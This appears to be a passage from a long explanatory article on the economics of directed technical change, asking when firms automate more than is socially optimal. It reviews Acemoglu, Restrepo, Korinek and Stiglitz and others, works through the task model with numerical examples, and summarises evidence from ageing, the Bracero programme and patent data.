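# Directed technical change and excessive automation: why firms may replace workers when society loses by it

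## When private and social gains from automation agree

Directed technical change is the branch of economics that studies which kinds of technology people invent and adopt, and how prices, taxes and market conditions influence that choice. It examines whether engineers and firms put their effort into machines that do a worker's job, tools that make the worker better at it, or products that require new kinds of jobs, whereas much of growth economics examines how fast technology advances. The vocabulary goes back to the British economist John Hicks, who in 1932 sorted inventions by whether they raise or lower the demand for labour at a given wage.

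The field's most contested claim is that automation can be excessive, meaning that profit-seeking firms may replace workers with machines beyond the point that is best for society. The claim draws attention because the real pay of less-educated workers in the United States has stagnated or fallen over several recent decades while productivity growth has been weak. *Tasks at work*, a handbook chapter by Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), traces much of the change in relative wages to automation.

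A firm buys a machine when the machine is cheaper than the worker, and a cheaper method normally uses fewer resources for the same result. In one idealised economy, every such purchase saves resources, so all of them together cannot leave society worse off. The arguments that automation can be excessive all start by changing at least one of that economy's assumptions.

### Labour, capital and three kinds of technology

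The two inputs to production that matter here are labour (people's working time) and capital (machines, equipment and software). The marginal product of an input is the extra output a firm gets from one more unit of it while everything else stays the same. A firm too small to affect wages or prices hires until another hour of work brings in only as much money as it costs. The hourly wage therefore equals the value of labour's marginal product.

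Other firms do the same, so in a competitive market the wage also measures the opportunity cost of an hour of labour. This is what the worker would produce, or value, in the best alternative use of the same time.

The labour share is the fraction of a country's or an industry's income that goes to workers. A workshop that adds 100 dollars of value to its materials and pays 60 dollars in wages has a labour share of 60 per cent.

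Economists who study automation divide production into tasks, units of work that a person can do or, once the technology exists, a machine can do. Making a smartphone, in the example that Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo use, takes design, chip manufacture, assembly, quality control, marketing and shipping, among much else, and a factory could give the assembly to craft workers, to low-skilled workers or to robots. New technology changes who does which task, and how well. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, show the main possibilities within a single trade, the electrician's:

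- An electric cable stripper replaces the hand tool. The electrician does the same job faster. This is augmentation.
- A robot installs the cabling in an office building by itself. The building has its cables and no electrician put them there. This is automation.
- Ethernet networks and fibre optics arrive, and somebody has to plan, install and maintain them. These are new tasks, work that did not exist before and in which people do better than machines.

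Augmentation, automation and new tasks all raise output per hour of work, but they affect the labour share differently. Augmentation leaves it roughly unchanged, since people and machines keep the tasks they had. Automation lowers it in the industry concerned, and new tasks raise it. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that augmentation can still lower workers' pay. For example, a better drill makes drilling cheaper, and if customers do not want much more drilling, the people who drill can end up earning less.

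### The competitive benchmark

Suppose a firm pays a cable installer 20 dollars an hour. Any other employer in town would pay the same, because an hour of the installer's time is worth that much to them. A robot can do the same hour of work for 17 dollars, including purchase, power and upkeep. That money pays for metal, electricity and engineers' time that could have produced 17 dollars' worth of something else.

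The firm saves 3 dollars by buying the robot, and the economy gains the same amount. The building gets the same cabling either way. The installer moves to another employer and produces 20 dollars of additional output, while the economy gives up 17 dollars of other goods to build and run the robot. Total output, net of the machine's cost, therefore rises by 3 dollars.

Private and social gains also agree when the robot is more expensive than the installer. If the robot cost 23 dollars, the firm would lose 3 dollars by using it and society would lose the same amount, so the firm would keep the installer. In either case, the manager does not need to think about society, because the wage already reflects the value of the installer's time elsewhere. When the robot is cheaper, the firm does not keep its 3-dollar gain for long. Rivals buy robots too, and the price of cabling falls until the saving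 reaches customers.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, state the general result using a model with many groups of workers and many tasks. When every worker's wage equals their opportunity cost, the market outcome is efficient, and new automation always raises productivity, total consumption and the average wage. Groups of workers can still lose if machines take over their tasks.

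The result about the average wage calls for some caution because it depends largely on how the model is set up. Firms can make any number of machines at a constant cost, and everything left after paying for machines goes to workers, so the average wage has to rise when consumption does. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, assume instead that production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. When machines can do everything labour does, total output still rises in their model, but the long-run gains go to the owners of that scarce resource.

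### Five conditions behind the benchmark

Private and social gains agree in the example of the robot and the installer because of several unstated assumptions, all of which economists have challenged.

1. Wages equal opportunity cost. If the installer earns more than any other employer would pay, the firm weighs the robot against a figure that is too high, and may buy a robot that costs more than the installer's time is worth. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that such gaps, which they call worker rents, are common and that automation tends to strike where they are largest.

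2. Taxes do not favour one input. Suppose a robot uses up 22 dollars of resources to do the installer's hour. It should stay in the warehouse. A tax break worth 4 dollars brings its price to the firm down to 18, and the firm buys it. Acemoglu (2021), in *The Post-COVID World, Inequality and Automation*, puts the effective tax rate on American labour above 25 per cent and the rate on software and equipment below 5 per cent in many cases.

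3. One firm's choice does not damage other firms' sales. In the benchmark the installer finds another job at the same pay and goes on spending as before. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask what happens if part of the lost pay never comes back. Laid-off workers then buy less from every firm in the sector, and the firm that automated keeps all of the cost saving while its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

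4. Workers can borrow, and the winners can share their gains. The example moved the installer to a new job overnight. Real moves take months or years, and somebody without savings or credit has to cut back sharply in the meantime. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, build a model around this delay and find that firms automate too fast. Sharing comes in because a rise in the total makes everyone better off only if some of the gain reaches the people who lost.

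5. Inventors' profits track social value. The example took the robot as given, but somebody chose to develop it when they could have worked on a better cable stripper. The standard defence of competitive markets is a theorem, the first welfare theorem, which holds that under ideal conditions no rearrangement of a market outcome can help one person without hurting another. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that it does not apply to innovation, where the inventor's return and society's return generally differ. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, add that once one line of technology pulls ahead, researchers and companies tend to follow it even if a neglected one would have been more productive.

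These failures differ in kind. When the wage is too high or the tax code favors machines, a firm can buy a robot that costs the economy more than it gives back. When workers cannot borrow, each robot may eventually be worth having, but the problem is how quickly the robots arrive and who bears the losses in the meantime. When research is distorted, firms choose sensibly among the machines on offer, but nobody has developed a better one.

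The list also leaves out costs that output figures don't measure. Acemoglu argues that employers ignore the social disruption that follows job loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that employed people may be happier and better citizens, a benefit firms don't consider when deciding whether to automate. These arguments are plausible, but the effects are hard to quantify.

The economist Joshua Gans makes a good case for setting out conditions rather than simply asking which technologies are good for workers. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, his reply to the paper with the electrician examples, he argues that economists should begin by asking what the market fails to price. They came to treat fossil fuels as a problem this way, because nobody was paying for the pollution. Without this step, Gans thinks, "pro-worker" is too vague to guide policy. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give a mixed verdict on tools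 that let less expert people do expert work, because such tools can lower the experts' pay. Gans observes that schools can lower experts' pay in the same way, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers.

The criticism is a little unfair. Acemoglu and colleagues do name market failures, such as managers automating to gain a larger share of a smaller total, and Gans admits this. But Gans is right that anyone who claims there is too much automation should first explain which condition fails.

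### Three meanings of "lowers welfare"

People who argue that firms automate too much also need to explain what "too much" means. Writers on automation use "lowers welfare" for at least three situations, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Automation sometimes reduces total consumption. In the example of the robot with the tax break, the installer produces 20 dollars' worth of output elsewhere, but the robot uses up 22 dollars' worth of resources, so total consumption falls by 2 dollars. That is a loss regardless of one's view of fairness. Acemoglu and Restrepo mean this kind of loss when they argue that automation can reduce productivity and consumption.

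Even when total consumption is growing, a government with limited tools may be able to improve on the market outcome. Economists call the outcome constrained inefficient if a government that faces the same frictions as everyone else could still improve on it. Such a government can tax robots, for example, but cannot send each displaced worker a transfer of the right size. Beraja and Zorzi find that the market outcome is constrained inefficient in their model, and that even a government with no preference for redistribution should slow automation. They estimate the welfare gain at 4 per cent. However, according to an earlier draft of their paper, *Inefficient Automation*, a government that could fully relieve workers' borrowing limits through taxes and transfers would have no need to tax automation.

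Automation can raise total income while making workers worse off. Whether welfare falls then depends on how one weighs the workers' losses against others' gains. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that if redistribution costs nothing, the winners can always compensate the losers and still come out ahead, though they may not do so. If redistribution is costly, compensation may use up the gain. Measured welfare still rises if a dollar counts the same for a rich innovator as for a poor worker, but it may fall if the worker's dollar counts for more. On this account, the Luddites, English textile workers who opposed machinery, were acting rationally. In later work, *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that influencing which technologies are developed is more valuable when the social safety net is less efficient.

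### Why a worker's loss is not by itself an inefficiency

An externality is an effect of a decision that falls on other people and that the decider ignores. In *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, Helbling (2010) describes the usual problem as prices that do not fully capture costs. For example, a factory may pollute a river and pay nothing to the fishermen downstream who lose their catch.

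A layoff also harms someone other than the firm that decides on it. Suppose installers work 100 hours at 20 dollars an hour, and robots take over 10 of those hours. The displaced hours go into other wiring jobs, where each further hour is worth a little less than the one before, and the last is worth 18 dollars. Competition then lowers the wage to 18 dollars for all 100 hours, so installers as a group lose 200 dollars. The economy gets about 190 dollars of extra wiring and spends 170 dollars on robots, so it gains about 20 dollars overall. Employers and customers must therefore gain about 220 dollars. Almost all of the installers' loss goes to them, whereas nobody gets the lost fish.

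Economists call this kind of effect, which reaches people only through prices and wages, a pecuniary externality. In the competitive benchmark, it redistributes income without reducing the total, so a drop in some workers' pay does not mean that there is too much automation.

Automation can be efficient even when it causes workers large and lasting losses. Asriyan (2026) studies automation of the tasks that junior workers do. Pay shifts to later in life, which makes careers that depend on long experience less attractive. Fewer people enter them, and workers can eventually be worse off than before. Yet the path to that outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no policy could prevent the loss without hurting at least some workers. Those hurt would include today's experienced staff, who receive the higher senior wages and never had to live on the lower junior ones.

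An important exception arises when insurance or credit markets are missing. Korinek and Stiglitz imagine people buying insurance before they know whether they will be workers or innovators. Everyone would want cover against an invention that sharply cuts their wage, and when the invention came, the winners would pay the losers under the contract. Nobody can buy such a policy, partly because it is hard to write a contract about something that does not exist yet. Without it, wage losses that would otherwise be transfers make the economy less efficient, and the same can happen when people cannot borrow.

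Korinek and Stiglitz's historical case is farming around 1900. Better methods lowered crop prices, which reduced farm incomes. Families needed money to move to the city, but their farms had lost their value and they could not borrow, so they stayed and bought fewer manufactured goods. That left workers in the towns worse off too. They offer this as one interpretation of the Great Depression.

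## What steers invention towards saving labour

Somebody had to develop the cable-installing robot before any firm could buy it, and that was worth doing only if installers earned enough for firms to want the robot. An engineer who expects installers to cost less than the robot will work on something else. Wages therefore affect automation both when firms choose among the machines on sale and, years earlier, when inventors choose what to work on.

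### From Hicks to the 1960s

Hicks argued in 1932 that people look for inventions "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive", where a factor is an input such as labour or capital. Economists call this induced innovation. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, treats the passage as one of the first statements of the idea.

The Australian economist W. E. G. Salter objected in the 1960s that firms want to cut total costs, not labour costs in particular. Suppose a workshop spends 60 dollars on wages and 40 on machines to make a batch of chairs. An engineer offers the owner two projects, one that would cut the wage bill by 5 dollars and one that would cut machine costs by 5 dollars. The owner has no reason to prefer either. A rise in wages doesn't change that, since a dollar saved on machines still lowers total costs as much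 as a dollar saved on wages.

The objection is a strong one, but it assumes that both projects save the same sum. Suppose a batch takes 60 dollars of labour and 40 dollars of machine time, and a year of engineering can cut either by 10 per cent. Cutting labour saves 6 dollars and cutting machine time saves 4, so the engineer works on labour. If wages rise by a fifth and the workshop keeps all its staff, cutting labour saves 7.20 dollars. But if the workshop responds by cutting more than a sixth of its staff, its wage bill falls below 60 dollars and the saving falls below 6. The incentive to save labour therefore depends on labour's share of the cost, which higher wages can raise or lower.

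Charles Kennedy, Paul Samuelson and others modelled this sort of choice in the 1960s. They assumed a menu of possible improvements, on which a faster fall in the labour needed per unit of output meant a slower fall in the capital needed. They wanted to know whether technical progress would in the long run raise only the productivity of labour, as the standard growth models assumed. The menu was the weak point, because nobody in these models did research or earned anything from it. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, calls the rules for choosing a direction ad hoc and notes that their exact form determined the results.

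Economic historians also took up Hicks's idea. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that nineteenth-century American industry mechanised faster than British industry because labour was scarce. Land was cheap, so a family could earn a good living from farming, and factories had to pay well to attract workers. Critics replied that American interest rates were also high, which made machines expensive too. Robert Allen has since made an argument similar to Habakkuk's about Britain's Industrial Revolution. The spinning jenny, the water frame and the carding machine all cut the labour needed to make cotton goods. They spread quickly in Britain, where wages were high, and slowly in France and India, where lower wages meant they saved less money. In fourteenth-century China, people had a sophisticated wheel for spinning hemp, but they later abandoned it and never adapted it to cotton. Mark Elvin suggests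 this was largely because labour was so cheap.

These histories fit Hicks's idea well, but they are weak tests of it. High-wage countries tend to differ from low-wage countries in many other ways, and a historian has only a few countries to compare.

### A model with two technologies

The 1960s models had no inventors. Acemoglu added them in papers from 1998 and 2002, which the 2023 paper restates in a more general form. In these models, the economy has two groups of workers, such as university graduates and everyone else. Each group makes its own product using machines designed for that group, and firms combine the two products into the final goods that people buy. A fixed number of scientists can invent machines for either group. Whoever invents a machine becomes its only efficient supplier and earns a profit on every copy sold.

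Scientists work on the kind of invention that earns more. They stop switching when a new machine for graduates and a new machine for other workers are equally profitable, and this balance determines the direction of technology.

If all machines sell at the same markup (the excess of price over the cost of producing one more unit), the profit from a new machine is proportional to

*p*^(1/β) × *L*

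where *p* is the price of what the group makes, *L* is the number of workers in the group, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much labour matters in production. Each part of the formula describes a separate influence on inventors:

- The market-size effect works through *L*. More workers in a group means more customers for machines designed for them.
- The price effect works through *p*. When a group's product is scarce it sells for more, and so machines that help to make it are worth more.

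The two effects work in opposite directions. If the number of graduates rises, inventors can sell more machines for graduates to use, but graduates also produce more, which lowers the price of their product.

Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution between the groups, σ, which measures how readily firms replace one group with the other when relative pay changes. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 1 per cent rise in graduates' relative pay leads firms to cut the ratio of graduates to other workers by about 1.5 per cent. When σ is above 1, firms can absorb extra graduates without much of a fall in price, so the market size effect is stronger. When σ is below 1, firms need the two groups in fairly fixed proportions, so extra graduates are hard to use and the price effect is stronger.

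Now let *h* be the number of graduates per other worker and *n* the number of machine types for graduates per machine type for others. If both kinds of machine are equally hard to invent, the scientists settle at

*n* = *h*^(σ − 1)

Suppose σ is 1.5 and the economy starts with equal numbers of graduates and other workers, equal pay, and equal numbers of machine types for each group. Then the number of graduates doubles relative to other workers. Before any scientist reacts, the price of graduates' output falls, which multiplies the profit on a graduate machine by 0.63, while the larger number of users multiplies it by 2. A new machine for graduates therefore earns 1.26 times as much as one for other workers, and scientists start to switch. Their inventions raise graduates' output further, which lowers its price again, and the advantage disappears once there are 1.41 machine types for graduates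 for every one for other workers.

With an elasticity of 0.5, the same doubling moves scientists away from graduate machines. The price effect multiplies the relative profit on a graduate machine by 0.25 and the market size effect multiplies it by 2, so the machine earns half as much as one for other workers. The number of graduate machine types gradually falls to 0.71 for each type made for other workers.

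The next table shows the results for four elasticities, including the pay of graduates relative to other workers before and after scientists respond.

| Elasticity of substitution | Graduate machine types per machine type for others | Relative pay of graduates, old technology | Relative pay of graduates, new technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
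| 3 | 4.00 | 0.79 | 2.00 |

Research also builds on earlier research. Acemoglu adds a number δ for this path dependence, which measures how much past advances in one kind of machine make further advances of that kind easier. The exponent in the formula becomes (σ − 1)/(1 − δσ). With an elasticity of 1.5 and a δ of 0.23, the doubling of graduates leads to 1.70 types of machine for graduates for every type for other workers, instead of 1.41. If δσ is greater than 1, the balance breaks down and all research ends up in one of the two fields.

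In the model, a higher markup on one kind of machine also usually draws research towards it. When the elasticity is above 1, cheaper energy or raw materials usually draw research towards the sector that uses them. The direction scientists choose is generally not the best one for society.

### Weak bias and strong bias

In every row of the table, graduates' pay is at least as high after scientists respond as before. Acemoglu calls this weak bias. When an input becomes more plentiful, the resulting change in technology raises the relative demand for it, or at least doesn't lower it.

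When the elasticity is above 1, graduates gain because they get more machines, and the machines make them more valuable. In the row for 0.5, graduates get fewer machines and still gain, because firms have little use for more of what graduates make. Better machines for graduates would add to the glut and push the price down by more than output went up, so graduates' relative pay is higher without those machines. Acemoglu proved in 2007 that weak bias holds under mild conditions, without the particular formulas used here.

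The row for an elasticity of 3 shows strong bias, the more surprising result. When graduates become twice as numerous, their relative pay doubles. With technology fixed, a larger supply always lowers relative pay, but here inventors respond strongly enough to outweigh that effect. In the model this happens when σ is greater than 2 − δ. Acemoglu has used the general mechanism to suggest why technology in rich countries has favoured educated workers for about eight decades while their supply was growing fast.

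The American Civil War produced an example of strong bias unrelated to education. The Union Navy's blockade cut British mills off from American cotton, so they turned to Indian cotton, which their spinning machines couldn't handle. Walker Hanlon, an economic historian, found a burst of new patents in spinning, but not in weaving or outside textiles. According to his price data, the new machines raised demand for Indian cotton so much that they more than reversed the initial fall in its price relative to American cotton.

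After the Dust Bowl, by contrast, Jacob Moscona found that inventors in the American Midwest turned towards the crops that soil erosion had damaged most. If market size had been the stronger effect, they would have abandoned those crops. Acemoglu reads this as a case with an elasticity below 1, where scarcity makes a product valuable enough to attract research. The model therefore allows invention to follow either plenty or scarcity, and it predicts nothing about a given industry until someone measures the elasticity.

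### Why scarce labour can still bring machines

Weak bias seems to contradict Habakkuk and Allen. In the model, technology shifts in favour of whichever input is plentiful, whereas in their histories inventors built machines because workers were scarce. Most standard models of economic growth also conflict with the histories. In these models, scarce labour slows innovation because there are fewer workers to use a new machine and high wages reduce the profits that would pay for it.

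A mechanical harvester that does the work of five pickers saves a tomato farmer five wages, so it is worth more when wages are high. If a better picking knife makes each picker's hour worth 2 dollars more, the farmer gains 2 dollars for every hour picked, so the knife is worth less when there are few pickers. A shortage of pickers, which raises wages, therefore encourages people to invent the harvester and discourages them from inventing the knife.

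Acemoglu proved in 2010 that scarce labour encourages advances in strongly labour-saving technologies and discourages advances in strongly labour-complementary ones. A technology is strongly labour saving if an advance in it lowers the marginal product of labour, and strongly labour complementary if an advance raises it.

To prove this, let *G*(*L*, θ) be what firms produce with *L* workers and technology at level θ, and let *C*(θ) be the cost of developing that technology. In the main version of the model, a single inventor supplies all firms and chooses θ to maximise *G* − *C*. The gain from a slightly higher θ is ∂*G*/∂θ, and a change in the number of workers alters that gain by ∂²*G*/∂*L*∂θ. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the same quantity also measures how a higher θ alters ∂*G*/∂*L*, the marginal product of labour. If it is negative, a higher θ lowers the marginal product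 of labour, and having fewer workers increases the gain from raising θ. If it is positive, both effects are reversed.

This also removes the conflict with weak bias. When pickers are scarce, inventors develop the harvester, which lowers the value of an extra picker, and neglect the knife, which would have raised it. Both responses make technology less favourable to labour. Plentiful labour has the opposite effect, which is weak bias. Habakkuk was writing about how fast machines improve, whereas the bias results concern whom the improvements favour.

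Acemoglu illustrates the theorem with an economy in which θ measures how far capital has taken over tasks from labour. The wage starts at 4 and θ at 0.75. The government then sets a minimum wage of 5. Inventors respond by raising θ to 0.80, and only 51 of every 100 workers keep their jobs. If θ had stayed at 0.75, about 72 would have kept them. So around 20 of the 49 lost jobs come from the inventors' response, and the rest from firms hiring fewer people at the higher wage. Total output can still rise in such an economy, because inventors capture only part of the value of a new technology and so develop too little of it to begin with.

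How often real technology is strongly labour saving is harder to say. It never is in the Cobb–Douglas production function, the workhorse formula of macroeconomics, at least while the exponents stay fixed. It can be when technology multiplies the effectiveness of each worker, but only if labour and capital are poor substitutes. If workers receive 60 per cent of income and capital 40, and output doubles when both inputs double, the elasticity between them has to be below 0.4. (Think of a workshop with ten machines: if each worker becomes twice as quick, an eleventh worker has even less to do.)

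Technology is most naturally labour-saving when machines take over whole tasks. Firms assign each task to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less, so higher wages shift more tasks to machines. Acemoglu shows that technology in models of this type tends to be strongly labour-saving, although some versions need an extra assumption, such as a fixed supply of land. In later versions, inventors can also create new tasks for people, and these can keep pace with automation in the long run.

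Wages have risen for two centuries, and Acemoglu grants that this makes it more plausible that technology complements labour on the whole. But wages can also rise over time when new technology lowers the value of an extra worker. In a model that runs over many periods, automating one more task today can lower wages at the margin while the knowledge accumulated from earlier automation keeps raising them. Acemoglu also allows that the machines of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries may have been labour saving, in the sense of lowering the value of an extra worker, and that today's may not be.

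### Ageing workforces

To test whether scarce labour encourages labour-saving invention, economists can look at places where workers became scarce for reasons unrelated to technology. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, study industrial automation using population ageing, which results from births decades earlier. Middle-aged and younger workers do most of the manual work in factories. When their numbers fall relative to older workers, manual labour becomes more expensive and machines that replace it should sell better.

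Countries that age quickly have more robots. In 2014 the United States had 8.4 industrial robots per thousand industrial workers, against 13.8 in Japan, 17.1 in Germany and 19.7 in South Korea. Acemoglu and Restrepo measure ageing as the rise in the ratio of workers over 56 to workers aged 21 to 55. An extra 10 percentage points of ageing is associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, which is large compared with the average increase of 3 between 1993 and 2014.

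Ageing is associated with inventing robots as well as buying them. In patent data from 69 countries, an extra 20 percentage points of ageing, roughly the gap between Germany and the United States, goes with a 24 per cent rise in robotics patents relative to all other patents. Patents on computers, nanotechnology and medicines show no such pattern.

The main worry about these comparisons is that something else, such as a strong engineering tradition, could produce both old populations and many robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo test this and other explanations. Their results hold when they predict ageing from birth rates between 1950 and 1984, so they cannot be explained by young workers moving to or away from countries because of robots. Ageing before 1990 does not predict robot adoption after 1993, though it probably would if some lasting national trait were responsible. Ageing countries also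 do not import more laundry or vending machines, so older consumers' liking for automated goods is unlikely to be the cause. These checks are good, but a comparison of countries can never rule out every other difference between them.

Acemoglu later used the same kind of data, for 66 countries from 1986 to 2015, to estimate the elasticity of substitution and the path dependence in the model of directed technology. He compared new automation patents, relative to the existing stock, with the ageing that people could already foresee for the following 15 years. In the long run, 1 per cent more ageing goes with a shift of about 1.14 per cent in the mix of patents towards automation. The estimates imply an elasticity of 1.69 and path dependence of 0.23. With ten-year periods instead of five-year ones, the long-run effect is 1.52 per cent and the elasticity is 1.85.

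An elasticity above 1 means that market size is the stronger effect here, so inventors work on automation because more firms want it. The estimates are not precise enough to show whether the response amounts to strong bias. Since the two inputs are capital and labour, strong bias would mean that a shortage of workers eventually lowers their pay relative to the return on capital. It requires an elasticity above 2 − δ. The five-year elasticity of 1.69 is just below its threshold of 1.77, and the ten-year elasticity of 1.85 is just above its threshold of 1.76.

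### The end of the Bracero programme

A sudden labour shortage provides a cleaner test than decades of ageing. From 1942 the Bracero programme brought Mexican workers to American farms on temporary contracts, and by the end they made up about 11 per cent of the seasonal farm workforce. The government closed the programme at the end of 1964, mainly to improve pay and conditions for American farm workers by making labour scarcer.

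Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, studied whether ending the bracero programme, which had brought Mexican farm workers to the United States, raised the wages of domestic farm workers. The closure shut out almost half a million workers, and some states had depended on them far more than others. If farming methods had stayed the same, wages should have risen most in the states that lost most workers. Clemens and colleagues found no detectable effect on wages or employment, and they could rule out a wage rise as large as theory predicts when methods don't change. Farmers had switched to methods that needed fewer workers, and to other crops.

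They studied the spread of machines that already existed. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, asked whether the shortage also led to new inventions. San studied 16 crops in which the share of foreign seasonal workers had ranged from 2 per cent of the workforce in tobacco to 55 per cent in lettuce, and used a text search to match 2,563 American harvesting and mowing patents from 1948 to 1985 to the crops they mentioned. San then compared patenting for crops that lost many workers with patenting for crops that lost few, before and after the programme ended.

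Before 1965 the two groups of crops followed similar paths. Afterwards, each extra percentage point of foreign labour in a crop's workforce was associated with 3.3 per cent more patents a year. For a typical difference between crops (one standard deviation, or about 16 points), that is 71 per cent more, or nearly three extra patents a year on top of an average of four. The increase peaked after three or four years and lasted at least 15. San thinks a few of the earliest inventions were probably almost ready and only needed a push, but that cannot explain an effect that lasted so long.

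The response was stronger for technology for the most labour-intensive jobs, as the 2010 theorem implies if those are the inventions that save labour. It also held when San predicted each crop's dependence on foreign workers from its distance to the Mexican border and from where people of Mexican origin lived in 1940. Sixteen crops is a small sample, though, and weighting patents by later citations lowers the estimate from 3.3 to 2.3 per cent.

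The shortage left farmers worse off. San found that farm values fell more in the counties that had relied more on braceros, at least within the states that took part in the programme. This is what one would expect if farmers had been choosing sensibly beforehand, since they could have bought or commissioned harvesting machines in 1960 but preferred to hire workers. New machines only partly made up for the loss of those workers. Induced invention therefore does not justify creating labour shortages on purpose, unless the inventions bring large benefits to people other than the farmers.

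### Wages and patents, firm by firm

The ageing and Bracero studies deal with the number of workers, while Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, look at wages directly. To identify automation patents, they searched the text of European patents for words such as "robot" and "numerical control", found the technical categories where such words are common, and counted every machinery patent in those categories as automation.

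The design works because firms that invent machines mostly sell them to other firms, often abroad. For example, a German maker of packaging machines that sells mostly in France faces the same conditions at home as one that sells mostly in Poland. If low-skilled wages jump in France, only the first has a new reason to develop machines that replace packers. Hémous and colleagues applied this reasoning to 3,236 firms and wages in 41 countries between 1997 and 2011. They inferred where each firm sold its machines from where it had taken out patents in earlier years.

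When the low-skilled wages that a firm's customers pay rise by 1 per cent, the firm files 2 to 5 per cent more automation patents about two years later. Its other machinery patents don't change. This is strong evidence for Hicks's version of the idea, because the same firms, selling to the same industries, increased only their labour-saving inventions.

Higher wages for high-skilled workers reduce automation patents, presumably because firms need engineers and technicians to run automated equipment. A 1 per cent rise in high-skilled wages lowers these patents by about as much as a 1 per cent rise in low-skilled wages increases them. A general rise in wages that left relative pay unchanged would therefore do little to automation patents. Hicks's wording implied that relative pay matters, but popular versions of the argument often leave this out.

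Hémous and colleagues also studied minimum wages and Germany's Hartz reforms. Minimum wages raise the cost of low-skilled labour, and they found that firms whose customers faced higher minimum wages filed more automation patents. The Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 increased the supply of labour and made low-skilled workers cheaper to hire. Foreign machine makers that sold a lot in Germany then filed fewer automation patents than those that sold little there.

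The result on minimum wages matters for whether automation can be excessive, because inventors respond to the wage their customers pay, whatever makes it high. A wage above the worker's opportunity cost can therefore distort what people invent as well as what firms buy.

Evidence from immigration is consistent with that from the Hartz reforms. A German policy assigned immigrants to particular places, and Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2020) found that inventors developed less automation technology in local labour markets that received more workers. Ethan Lewis had earlier found that metal and equipment plants in American cities adopted more automation in the 1980s where fewer low-skilled immigrants arrived.

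If cheap labour discourages automation, automation should slow its own growth. Machines displace workers, who push wages down elsewhere, and lower wages make the next machine less profitable to invent. San expects this to limit the growth of artificial intelligence and the unemployment it causes. But the effect depends on how far wages fall. Where a minimum wage or a union contract holds them up, labour does not get cheaper, and inventors have no reason to stop.

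## How automation changes wages and the labour share

Automation slows itself down only if it makes labour cheaper, which it does not always do. It pushes wages down by displacing workers, but it also makes production cheaper, so firms produce more and want more people for the jobs machines still cannot do, which pushes wages up. Either effect can be larger, and economists work out which using the task model, in which firms divide tasks between people and machines.

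### The task model

*Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) traces the idea to a 1961 paper by Champernowne. Joseph Zeira turned it into a theory of growth in *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998). In that theory, people keep inventing machines, like the spinning jenny, that need less labour and more capital, and these pay for themselves only where wages are high. Productive countries pay high wages, so they mechanise first and pull further ahead of the rest.

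Nakamura and Zeira point out two problems with the 1998 model. Inventors in it only automate, so people gradually run out of tasks and the labour share falls towards zero. The model also has no growth beyond what increases in capital and labour explain, although economists regularly measure such growth. Both problems go away if new tasks for people keep appearing.

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models both automation and the creation of new tasks. Tasks are ordered by how good people are at them, and machines can do only those below a technological limit. For these tasks, firms use a machine or a person, whichever costs less. Automation raises the limit. New tasks are added at the top of the order, where people are at their best, and each one replaces the simplest task at the bottom. Zeira's model is the special case with no new tasks.

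### A worked example

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, use a simple version in which firms always spend the same amount on every task. Let *J* be the share of tasks that machines do. The economy's capital *K* spreads evenly over those tasks, so each gets *K*/*J*. Its workers *L* spread over the rest, so each of those gets *L*/(1 − *J*). If one unit of either input does one unit of any task it can do, total output is

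*Y* = (*K*/*J*)^*J* × (*L*/(1 − *J*))^(1 − *J*)

Because spending is equal on every task, capital earns a share *J* of all income and labour earns 1 − *J*. The wage is labour's income divided by the number of workers, (1 − *J*)*Y*/*L*, and the return on a unit of capital is *JY*/*K*.

In an economy with one unit of labour and two of capital, where machines do 40 per cent of tasks, output is 5^0.4 × 1.67^0.6, or 2.59, and the wage is 60 per cent of that, 1.55. If inventors then find a way for machines to do 50 per cent of tasks, while capital and labour stay the same, output rises about 9 per cent, to 2.83, but the wage falls by about the same percentage, to 1.41.

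Output rises because automation balances labour and capital better across tasks. Before, each task that people did had 1.67 units of labour, while each task that machines did had 5 units of capital. Handing a tenth of all tasks to machines changes these figures to 2 and 4. But with more labour on each remaining task, one more worker adds less to output, so the wage falls.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, split the change into two parts:

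- The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when capital takes over its tasks. Here workers used to get 60 cents of each dollar of income and now get 50. That alone would cut the wage by a sixth, or 17 per cent.
- The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour in the remaining tasks when production gets cheaper. Here it adds 9 per cent.

Together they multiply the wage by 1.09 × 0.83, which is 0.91.

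### Better machines for the same tasks

Most growth models do not include tasks. Output is *F*(*A*ₖ*K*, *A*ₗ*L*), where technology multiplies the effective amount of capital or labour. In the worked example, if each machine becomes twice as productive but takes over no new task, the effect is the same as doubling the capital. Output rises 32 per cent and the labour share stays at 60 per cent, so the wage also rises 32 per cent. If each worker became twice as productive instead, output and the wage would both rise 52 per cent.

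The effect of a new welding robot on pay depends heavily on whether it replaces an older robot or a welder. Replacing an older robot with a better one raises pay much as extra capital would, and Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a deepening of automation. Replacing a welder moves the welding from a worker to a machine.

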